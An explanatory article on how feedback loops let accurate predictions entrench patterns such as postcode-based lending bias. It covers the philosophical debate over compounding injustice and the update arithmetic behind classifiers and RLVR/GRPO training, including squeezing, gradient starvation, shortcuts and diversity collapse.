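# Feedback loops in which a model's accurate predictions reinforce the patterns that produce them

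## What the loop is and who judges an output accurate

In machine learning, a feedback loop exists when a model's outputs have effects that return to the model and change its later outputs. In one kind of loop, someone or something judges whether an output is accurate, and the model comes to rely more or less on whatever produced it. Models ordinarily learn this way and could not improve without it. But the same process can entrench a pattern that people have good reason to dislike, such as a stereotype, because each output judged accurate reinforces it. Computer scientists, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers have all worked on parts of the problem, and they disagree about what exactly is wrong when an accurate prediction perpetuates an old inequality.

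### One turn of the loop

Suppose a bank has the records of several thousand old loans, and for each one it knows the borrower's income, the borrower's postcode and whether the money came back. It trains a model on these records to predict whether a new applicant will repay. Income and postcode are *features*, meaning properties of the input that the model can take into account. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how far it pushes the prediction up or down. (Large neural networks have billions of weights, and hardly any of them correspond to something as tidy as a postcode, but the idea carries over.)

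The loop starts with a *pattern*, which is any regularity the model uses to produce an output. Suppose a bank's old records contain many defaults from one postcode, so its model has a weight that counts against anyone who lives there. When a woman from that postcode applies for a loan, the model's *output* is a prediction that she will default. The bank lends to her anyway, at a higher interest rate. The *verdict* is whether she has repaid two years later. In the *update*, the bank adds her record to the data and retrains the model. The weight against her postcode shrinks if she repaid, and stays the same or grows a little if she defaulted. The bank then uses the retrained model on the next applicant from her postcode, and the loop begins again.

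The bank may never have given the model anyone's race, as with a lender discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Because of housing segregation, postcode tracks race as well as repayment, so the model may turn away Black applicants at close to the rate it would have reached by using race directly. Philosophers dispute whether that makes postcode a "proxy" for race. On one account it doesn't, because postcode predicts repayment partly through its link with wealth and income, not only through its link with race. On another it does, because past housing discrimination is part of the reason postcode and race are linked. Whichever account is right, the update preserves the model's weight on postcode if the prediction comes true.

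Language models go through the same loop when developers train them by reinforcement learning, which scores their outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a question. The score is called the *reward*, and in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program assigns it. In the routine *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several candidate solutions to a question, a verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text. The pattern that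 becomes more or less likely may be a way of setting out an algebra problem or a habit of checking the result before answering, and is seldom a single feature.

### Where the verdict comes from

RLVR checks a model's output against an *answer key*, a set of correct answers that somebody fixed independently of the model in training. The key stays the same however often the model gets a problem wrong. A key can contain mistakes, and if it covers only the final answer, the model will be rewarded for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The bigger limitation is that many questions have no answer key. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation offer no ground truth for a program to check, so developers who want to train on them use people's preferences or values instead.

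The bank relies instead on a recorded outcome in the world. Such records are often less reliable than an answer key. Sometimes the record doesn't quite match what the model is meant to predict. Courts want to predict crime, but what they have is arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Sometimes the prediction has affected the outcome. The woman in the example pays more interest because the model rated her a risk, and the extra interest makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they are about, gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when a traffic service forecasts a clear road and drivers fill it. And if the bank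 turns an applicant down, there is no repayment or default to record.

A third way to judge accuracy is to use the model itself. Developers who lack an answer key can have the model answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that match it. This works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that if the model is systematically wrong and its attempts agree on the same wrong answer, the reward reinforces the error. It proposes taking the reward from a second model of a different family. This should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, but they may share many mistakes if they learned from much the same text.

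People also give verdicts, as when they compare two chatbot replies or write performance reviews. The problem here is usually that the verdicts and the model's patterns come from the same source. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) describes an employer who trains a hiring model on managers' ratings of past staff. If the managers rate women lower than men for equally good work, the model learns to predict lower ratings for women. If the same managers then review the new recruits, a woman with a low predicted score receives a low rating, and the prediction looks accurate. This can happen even if the managers never see the prediction, because their prejudice produced both the pattern the model learned and the new ratings.

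So a verdict can lose its independence in two ways: the model's output may influence it, or a shared source of error may make it wrong in the same places as the model. Either way, the model can appear more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 applicants from one postcode would all repay on ordinary terms, but a model predicts that 20 of them will default. An independent verdict marks all 20 predictions as errors, and the update pushes against the pattern that produced them. If the verdict is instead wrong along with the model in 15 of those 20 cases, the model appears to be 95 per cent accurate when it is 80 per cent accurate. The bad pattern then has 15 apparent successes and 5 failures, so retraining will tend to strengthen it.

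Independent judging allows errors to correct a model, but it doesn't protect against a pattern that is true. An accurate answer key or repayment record will confirm a true pattern every time, including one that people would rather see disappear.

### What "bias" can mean

The word "bias" makes this harder to discuss because it covers several problems that can occur separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate".

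In statistics, bias is systematic error. If the bank's model forecasts that 12 per cent of borrowers in a postcode will default, and year after year only 8 per cent do, its forecasts for that postcode are biased. In public debate, the word more often refers to unequal outcomes between groups, such as the bank approving 70 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. That gap can exist even if every forecast is right. A stereotype is a pattern that attaches an expectation to a person because of their group. It may be false, exaggerated, or correct on average but wrong about a particular applicant.

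Accuracy and equality can conflict, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated a far larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as high risk. Yet defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool can't in general be equal by both measures if the two groups reoffend at different rates.

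A loop can also perpetuate, amplify or create a bias. If the bank's approval gap is 20 points and stays at 20 points through five rounds of retraining, the loop has *perpetuated* it. If the gap grows to 30 points, the loop has *amplified* it. A loop *creates* a bias if, for example, two postcodes repay equally well, but a few early borrowers in one of them default by bad luck and the bank stops lending there before it can find out that it was bad luck. Pagan and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, conclude from a literature review and a simulation that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce biases. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, showing that a model copied a gap from its training data doesn't show that a loop widened the gap.

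### Merton's prophecy

The idea that a belief can create its own evidence is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton gave it its modern name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it isn't, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the following day the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts behaviour which makes it come true. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet.

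Merton used the bank as a parable, but his main application of the idea was to racial discrimination, as Biggs (2009) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers after the First World War took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists cited this as proof that they had been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error". His evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking was that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members. This is suggestive, though those unions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Merton thought the circle would break only when people gave up the belief that started it, and he doubted that educational campaigns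 could bring this about.

In the loop's terms, the unionists' verdict was a recorded outcome that their own prediction had helped to produce. But Merton's prophecies start out false, whereas people in the postcode the lender marked down may really default more often, and may have done so before any bank built a model.

### Accurate because of past injustice

Hellman, a legal theorist, separates two ways in which injustice gets into data. It can make the data wrong, as with the prejudiced managers, or it can shape the facts that the data correctly records. Better data collection should reduce the first problem over time, but it does nothing for the second.

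Her example is a man called Darnell, who earns less than he otherwise would because employers have discriminated against him for his race. He applies for a mortgage. The lender knows that relying on income will exclude many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to look for other predictors and finds credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit, discrimination affects people's health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new features therefore also reflect the effects of discrimination, and if the model predicts that Darnell is a poor risk, it may well be correct.

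Hellman argues that the lender who turns Darnell down *compounds* the injustice. She defines this as taking an injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting, and thereby making its harm worse. The clearest case is an insurer that charges a woman more for life cover because her partner has beaten her. The price is actuarially correct, since victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die during the term of the policy, but it adds a financial harm to the harm of the abuse. Hellman doesn't claim that compounding is always forbidden. She thinks it gives a moral reason against the decision, which other reasons can outweigh, and she allows that in hiring and lending this reason may help only applicants who fall just short. An insurer that acts on it when competitors don't may lose customers to them, so she thinks a law may be necessary. She denies that greater accuracy would solve the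 problem.

Some philosophers answer that fairness consists in accuracy. Brian Hedden holds that a risk score is fair only if it means the same thing for every group. Benjamin Eva holds that average scores should follow the real rates in each group, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Eva with the example of an airport queue, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers differ in risk, and most people consider this equal treatment fair.

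Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes a more damaging reply by challenging the idea of compounding itself. He grants that there is something ugly about an insurer who bases a woman's premium on abuse she has suffered, because that insurer makes use of the wrong, but most selection isn't like that. Suppose a parole board gives prisoners a personality test for violent tendencies, and one prisoner scores badly because someone abused him as a child. The board has no interest in the abuse and would want to know about violent tendencies even if no one had ever harmed a child. Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman herself accepts that a shopkeeper may open next door to a rival weakened by a robbery, so long as the robbery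 isn't the reason. The same seems to apply to a lender whose only reason is the applicant's ability to repay.

According to Eidelson, Hellman answers that their intuitions may simply differ here. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, suggests that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off is a simpler explanation of the intuitions behind Hellman's cases. Eidelson's reply seems to succeed for a feature like income, which would predict repayment even in a perfectly just society. It is weaker for postcode, because segregation is the only reason a postcode reveals some of what it does about a borrower, and to that extent the lender is making use of the injustice.

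Accurate prediction can also be defended on practical grounds. If the bank relaxes its criteria and many of the new borrowers default, they could lose their homes and end up worse off than if they had been refused a loan under the stricter, more unequal policy. That depends on the loans and the borrowers, and Eidelson offers it only as a possibility.

Eidelson does not conclude that accurate selection is harmless either. On this view, the concern is its effect on the future. When opportunities keep going to the people most likely to succeed, they keep going to the groups that already had them. This would happen even if an employer knew exactly which candidates would perform best. Real predictions make it worse, because people from disadvantaged groups who would do well tend to look less like earlier successes, so a model is more likely to miss them. If members of a group expect rejection,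 it can also be rational for them to invest less in their skills. Employers who expect less of them are then right to do so, and the pattern can continue without anyone making a false prediction. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, reaches a similar view of risk assessment in criminal justice. Neither removing the inputs that correlate with race nor abandoning algorithms will reach the source of the inequality, because all prediction uses the past to guess at the future.

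## Theory of one update: what a right answer strengthens and a wrong answer weakens

A verdict changes a model through a small calculation, which anyone can do by hand for a simple model. A classifier like the bank's and a language model under reinforcement learning use nearly the same formula, but with different targets. The classifier's update moves its prediction towards what the borrower did, while the language model's update moves the model towards or away from an answer it produced itself.

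### How a classifier learns from an outcome

Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment. It multiplies each of an applicant's features by that feature's weight and adds the results to get a score, *s*. It then converts the score into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

When the outcome arrives (1 for repayment, 0 for default), training measures how bad the prediction was with a *loss*. The usual choice is −log *p* if the borrower repaid and −log(1 − *p*) if she didn't, so the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what happened. To reduce the loss, the training program needs to know how it changes with the score. The slope of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which makes the slope of the loss *p* − 1 after a repayment and *p* after a default. Both equal the prediction minus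 the outcome. Each weight moves the score in proportion to its feature, so a step that lowers the loss is:

weight change = rate × (outcome − prediction) × feature

The rate is a number the developer picks to set the size of the steps.

The middle term is the model's error. If the model gave a borrower a 0.99 chance of repaying and she repays, the error is 0.01 and the weights hardly move. If she defaults, the error is −0.99 and the weights move 99 times as far in the other direction. In ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known outcomes, a wrong prediction therefore usually changes the weights more than a right one does.

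The right predictions still matter. If 99 out of 100 such borrowers repay, their small upward pushes add up to 0.99, and the one default cancels them exactly. In general, the weight on a yes-or-no feature settles when the model's average prediction for people with that feature matches how often they repay. So if the records are fixed, a classifier's correct predictions help keep a pattern at the strength the records support, rather than strengthening it indefinitely.

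The exception is a feature that never fails in the records. Its weight can keep growing, but ever more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) proves for a small network and very simple data that the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of training time.

### Credit for bystanders

The last term in the formula, the feature, determines which weights change. The update changes the weight of every feature that is present by the same amount, whether or not that feature had anything to do with the outcome.

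Suppose a model has two features, "qualified" (the applicant has a steady and sufficient income) and "lives in postcode P". Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. A qualified applicant from P borrows and repays. The model had predicted 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and both weights rise to 0.5. Living in P had nothing to do with the repayment, but the model could not have learned that from this one record.

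Next, an unqualified applicant from P borrows and defaults. Only the postcode is active, so the score is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.62. The error is −0.62, and the postcode weight falls from 0.5 to −0.12. The weight on qualification stays at 0.5. The second borrower has taken back the credit that the postcode got from the first. (It has overshot slightly, because at a rate of 1 a single case moves the weights a long way. Real training takes much smaller steps over many records.)

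If the second case never occurs, or the bank never records it, the postcode's weight stays at 0.5. The model then gives an unqualified applicant from P a 0.62 chance of repaying and an unqualified applicant from anywhere else a 0.5 chance, only because a qualified borrower from P once repaid. More repayments by qualified people from P won't correct this, since they raise both weights equally. A repayment by a qualified borrower from another postcode won't either, since it correctly raises the weight on qualification to 0.88 but leaves the postcode's weight unchanged. The postcode's weight falls only when the model overestimates the chance that an applicant from P will repay. One such case may not be enough, because if another qualified applicant from P repays after the default, the postcode's weight rises again from −0.12 to 0.28.

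The same arithmetic can also assign undeserved blame to a feature. Suppose the weights start at zero again and the first borrower is an unqualified applicant from P who defaults. The postcode is the only active feature, so its weight absorbs the whole update and drops to −0.5. The next applicant from P is qualified, but the model gives her only a 0.38 chance of repaying. If the bank refuses everyone below 0.5, she gets no loan and can't show that the prediction was wrong. This is the problem of one-sided feedback.

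The formula also gives the effect of one person's record on every other applicant's score. When all features are yes-or-no, another applicant's score changes by the rate times the error times the number of active features the two people share. After the first repayment above, the score rises by 1 for a qualified applicant from P and by 0.5 for an unqualified applicant from P, and it doesn't change for someone who shares neither feature.

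*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a version of this for neural networks, replacing the count of shared features with a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs. In a network learning to read handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of 9s, because the two look alike. Similarly, when language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters were trained on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies, learning the reply to one prompt made the model more likely to give that reply to a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations in which a model answers one question with facts that belong to another.

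Training can also reinforce parts of an answer that did not help make it right. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes how RLVR gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same reward. If a solution to an algebra problem tries a method that leads nowhere, drops it and then solves the problem another way, the reward strengthens the failed attempt as well as the steps that worked. Other samples can correct this, but only if the same failed attempt also appears in wrong answers. Some algorithms judge parts of an answer separately. Zhu and colleagues note that one of them, PPO, assigns credit more finely by estimating at each token how well the answer is going.

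### How a language model learns from its own answer

A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. (A real model does this one token at a time. Treating an answer as a single choice keeps the arithmetic short.)

The developer wants to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all answers of each answer's probability times its reward. There are far too many answers to list, so the developer has to work from samples. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the average reward is itself an average, over answers drawn from the model, of the reward times the slope of the log-probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) sets out this form, known as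 the *policy gradient*. The developer can therefore use a handful of scored samples to estimate which way to adjust the model.

With a softmax, the adjustment for one sampled answer is:

change in the sampled answer's logit = rate × advantage × (1 − its probability)

change in any other answer's logit = −rate × advantage × that answer's probability

The update follows the same rule as the classifier's, with the model's own answer in place of the recorded outcome. It moves the model towards an answer if the answer's *advantage* is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative. The advantage is based on how far the answer's reward is above or below the average for the same question. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model answers each question several times, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard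 deviation. If 6 out of 8 attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If only 2 are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Each answer with the rarer result therefore counts for more, much as a surprising outcome does for the bank's classifier. If all 8 attempts get the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

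Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C. The table shows the new probabilities after one update with a learning rate of 1. The advantage is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Sampled answer | Verdict | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| B | right | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| C | right | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| A | wrong | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
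| B | wrong | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| C | wrong | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Being marked right raises an unlikely answer's probability more than a likely one's: B gains 0.29 when the model samples it, against 0.14 for A. But the model samples A twice as often, so B won't necessarily catch up. The answers that the model didn't sample lose probability, whether or not they are correct. If A and B are both correct, B loses more than a third of its probability when A is rewarded once. Lochab and colleagues point out that an answer can lose probability this way just because it wasn't sampled, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

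### Where the probability goes after a wrong answer

In the last row of the table, the model samples C, which is wrong, and the probability of B goes down, even though nobody has tested B and it may be right.

The update raises A's logit by 0.6 and B's by 0.3, and lowers C's by 0.9. Before normalization, this multiplies A's probability by 1.82, B's by 1.35 and C's by 0.41. The resulting values add up to 1.54, so the softmax divides each of them by 1.54. B's probability falls even though its logit rose, because 1.35 is less than 1.54. A's probability rises by 0.11, of which about 0.07 comes from C, the wrong answer, and about 0.04 from B. B also falls when the steps are tiny, so the large learning rate is not the cause.

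When the update makes C less probable, whichever of A and B is already more probable gains more than its proportional share of what C loses. The split would be proportional if the update raised both logits by the same amount, but it raises each logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, and the softmax then magnifies the difference. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives an intuitive reason. One way to make C less probable is to increase the total that the softmax divides by, and raising the largest logit increases that total most.

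Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, the probability of the penalised answer always falls and that of the likeliest other answer always rises. The effect on the rest depends on how the probabilities were spread. If all the answers started out equal, the others share the gain evenly. If one answer already dominates, all the others tend to fall, and more so when the penalised answer was unlikely to begin with. For example, if A, B and C start at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, penalising C cuts B to 0.04. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a bare softmax classifier, so it isn't specific to large language models.

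Ren and Sutherland also found this effect in real language models. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and is supposed to make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Over eight passes through the data, the model gave a lower probability to almost every reply they tracked, even the preferred one. Most of the lost probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. The log-probability of this top choice rose from −113 to −63, a bigger rise than ordinary training on the preferred replies had given those replies. The top choice may not be a good one, and Ren and Sutherland note that this reinforces whatever bias the model had before training. As a remedy, they first trained the model on both replies in each pair, so that the rejected one was no longer improbable when DPO began to penalise it. After four passes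 of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60 per cent.

This experiment probably overstates the problem for RLVR. Its rejected replies came from a dataset, and many were ones the model would hardly ever have given. In RLVR the model generates the answers itself, so the penalised ones are usually fairly likely under the model, and the squeeze is weaker.

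Researchers disagree about whether this effect is harmful when wrong answers are penalized. Zhu and colleagues present it as a strength because the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to alternatives that the model's earlier training made plausible, and the updates stop once the mistakes stop. They argue that penalties therefore preserve a variety of answers, and they tested this by training models on wrong answers alone. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes essentially the same formula but argues that already likely answers gain more probability, leaving too little for valid but unlikely lines of reasoning. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) adds that a penalty might make the mistake more likely when models are trained to act as agents.

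The table suggests that both sides can be right, depending on which answer fails. If A is wrong, a penalty lowers it from 0.6 to 0.44 and both alternatives gain. If B or C is wrong, the penalty makes A stronger. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and proposes a heavier penalty only when the wrong token was the model's top choice. It also proposes spreading some of the credit for a right answer over the other likely tokens.

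In this feedback loop, penalties are good at correcting a model whose most likely answer is wrong, because the model keeps sampling that answer and being penalised for it. When the most likely answer is right, the penalties fall on other answers and make it even more likely, at the expense of alternatives that may be just as good. If the right answer is very unlikely to start with, penalties may do little to raise its probability. *ExPO* (2025) concludes that penalties alone aren't effective unless the model already gives the correct outputs a high probability.

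### When an easy feature leaves nothing to learn

In the bank example, a counterexample could weaken an irrelevant feature that had been strengthened. But an irrelevant feature can also prevent the relevant one from being strengthened in the first place.

Suppose the postcode weight has already reached 4.6, which is enough by itself for a prediction of 0.99. When a qualified applicant from P repays, the error is 0.01, so the weight on qualification rises by 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. Each further repayment adds even less, because both weights rise and the error shrinks. It would take about 85 repayments to raise the qualification weight by as much as one would have raised it at the start. The model learns little about qualification because there is almost no error left to reduce, not because qualification is uninformative.

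Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this *gradient starvation* (the gradient is the collection of slopes that training follows). They studied a small network trained on data in which every example of one class contains a common feature and only some contain a rarer one. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Suppose the rarer feature is present in a tenth of the examples, and training stops once the network assigns 99.99 per cent probability to the correct class for examples that have only the common feature. They proved that the network will then assign at most 72 per cent probability to the correct class for an example that has only the rarer one. The proof makes strong assumptions about the data and the network's starting point, but they also ran a test on real photographs. They brightened every picture of a dog, darkened every picture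 of a cat and trained an ordinary network to tell them apart. It classified the altered test pictures perfectly but was right on only 43.2 per cent of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing, even though the training pictures had also shown the animals' ears and whiskers.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the wider problem its usual name. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. The paper describes networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and then relied on how common pneumonia was there. As long as the scans came from the same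 hospitals, most of its predictions were marked correct, so training did little to make it learn about lungs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind won't solve this, because even very large datasets contain the same systematic links between an object and its surroundings.

The 2018 paper attributed starvation to frequency, with common features starving rare ones, whereas *Gradient Starvation* (2020) emphasises strength. By its definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained network less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are linked in the data, although the proof treats the network as approximately linear. It also proposes *spectral decoupling*, which penalises extreme scores. This keeps the network from becoming so confident from one feature alone that the error vanishes,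 so the other features still have something to contribute.

One of its tests, which bears directly on social bias, was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures, so gender was a useful clue to hair colour. An ordinary network was right 94.6 per cent of the time overall but only 40.4 per cent on blond men. With spectral decoupling, accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2 per cent, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent. This required tuning four settings for the purpose.

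In a second test of the remedy, networks had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The colour of a digit usually indicated the answer in training, but that link was reversed in the test. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7 per cent, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of a network trained without colour. The network with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour rule, but it had also learned the shapes and usually gave them more weight at test time. The researchers chose the settings with access to the test conditions, which a bank or an employer wouldn't have, so 68.4 per cent is probably optimistic for practical use.

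A shortcut is also hard to remove once a network has learned it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) points out that with losses of this type, updates shrink as training goes on, so even if they would eventually eliminate a spurious feature, they can take exponentially long to do it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks as tending to learn easier features whenever these are enough to classify correctly, and Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, still found traces of shortcuts in many network failures, including bias towards majority groups.

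*Gradient Starvation* suggests that starving the weaker features can also be useful when the dominant feature is sound, because it keeps the network from learning accidental patterns in its training data. But an update gives the same credit to a sound feature and a shortcut until a case arises where the two predict different answers.

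## Theory of repeated updates: how the likeliest right answer gains on the others

Many questions have more than one right answer, and even a question with a single right answer can often be solved in several ways. A pupil can find the area of a triangle with trigonometry or coordinates, and both solutions count as correct if only the area is checked. Suppose a language model starts out using trigonometry four times as often as coordinates. One update barely changes that ratio, but after thousands of updates the model may use trigonometry almost every time, which researchers call *diversity collapse*, or it may still use both methods at the old ratio. Theorists have derived both results from different assumptions about how training changes a model. To keep the mathematics manageable, they treat each method as one answer with its own probability, although a real model could write out the same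 method in many different ways.

### What the reward leaves open

In RLVR the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is the total probability of the correct answers. If the model answers correctly using trigonometry 40 per cent of the time and using coordinates 10 per cent of the time, and is wrong the other half of the time, the average reward is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if each method accounted for 25 per cent, or if trigonometry accounted for all 50 per cent.

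Lochab and colleagues call this indifference. They prove that every policy that gives all its probability to correct answers is optimal, whether it always uses one method or uses twenty equally often. GRPO is indifferent too, because all correct answers in a group receive the same advantage.

Training can change the split. The objective scores every split equally, so the final split depends on the path training takes.

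### How a lead grows

Lochab and colleagues argue that the path favours whichever correct answer is already ahead. In a group of *K* sampled answers, an answer with probability *p* appears *K* × *p* times on average. With 8 samples, trigonometry appears 3.2 times and coordinates 0.8 times. Each appearance brings the same advantage, so trigonometry gets four times as much reinforcement in total and its logit rises further. In the next round it makes up a larger part of the sample, and the process repeats. For two correct answers with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is:

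rate × advantage × *K* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

This is positive whenever the first answer is likelier than the second.

Averaged over everything the model might sample, the policy gradient changes each answer's logit by the learning rate times the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At a learning rate of 1, one step raises the logit of trigonometry by 0.20 and that of coordinates by 0.05, and lowers that of the wrong answer by 0.25. After the softmax, their probabilities are about 0.50, 0.11 and 0.40. Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and both correct methods become more likely. But the ratio between them also rises, from 4 to 4.6, which a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice.

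If the same calculation continues in very small steps, the model's probability of using coordinates never rises much above 11 per cent. It starts to fall once coordinates lose probability to trigonometry faster than they gain it from wrong answers, which are becoming rarer. When accuracy reaches 99 per cent, the model uses coordinates about 3 per cent of the time and trigonometry about 96 per cent.

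The argument's last step concerns correct answers that have become too rare to sample. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of 8. When it doesn't appear, it loses a little probability to the correct answers that do. Lochab and colleagues describe this loss as irreversible, which is a bit too strong for an answer at 1 per cent, because it still appears occasionally and then gets the same reward as any other correct answer. A real model might also recover a method on one question by succeeding with it on a similar one. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, though, the loss is close to irreversible.

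One correct answer can become more likely than another even if both start out equally likely. If a model is equally likely to use two methods and produces 8 correct solutions, the chance of an even split is only 27 per cent. Any other split reinforces one method more, and the model is then more likely to use that method from then on.

The proof that the ratio grows faster and faster assumes that the advantage of a correct answer stays constant. But in GRPO, that advantage shrinks as accuracy rises and is zero when every answer in the group is correct. In the triangle example, the ratio would keep growing as long as training continued, but more and more slowly, so how far the collapse goes depends partly on when the developer stops training.

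Lochab and colleagues also ran the process on a small artificial policy, a softmax over a limited list of outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability. The number of times each correct output appeared matched the prediction, the likelier ones received larger updates, and the gap widened until nearly all the probability was on the output that had started ahead. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them at random. This confirms that the steps of the argument fit together, but it can't confirm that language models behave this way, because the proof assumes a separate logit for each output, which the artificial policy has and a language model doesn't.

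### Why another theory finds no favourite

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that GRPO doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers. They describe training with the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to model evolution. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its score minus the average score. Under GRPO, all correct answers to a question have the same score, so their probabilities grow by the same percentage.

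The two theories differ in one factor, the answer's probability. With a plain gradient on the logits, as in the worked step, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability. The replicator equation doesn't include that factor, so the logits for trigonometry and coordinates would each rise by 0.5 in the step above, instead of by 0.20 and 0.05. The next table compares both versions from the same starting point, using small steps and ignoring random variation from sampling.

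| Accuracy | Plain gradient: trigonometry | Plain gradient: coordinates | Replicator: trigonometry | Replicator: coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 11% | 56% | 14% |
| 90% | 82% | 8% | 72% | 18% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 79% | 20% |

For a simple softmax policy trained by GRPO, the plain gradient is the right choice. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the combined updates raise a correct answer's logit by exactly the learning rate times the advantage times the number of times the answer appeared. The replicator equation describes the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. Developers seldom train language models that way. However, neither column of the table predicts how a real language model will behave, because a language model has no separate logit for "trigonometry". It builds a solution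 token by token from weights that all its solutions share.

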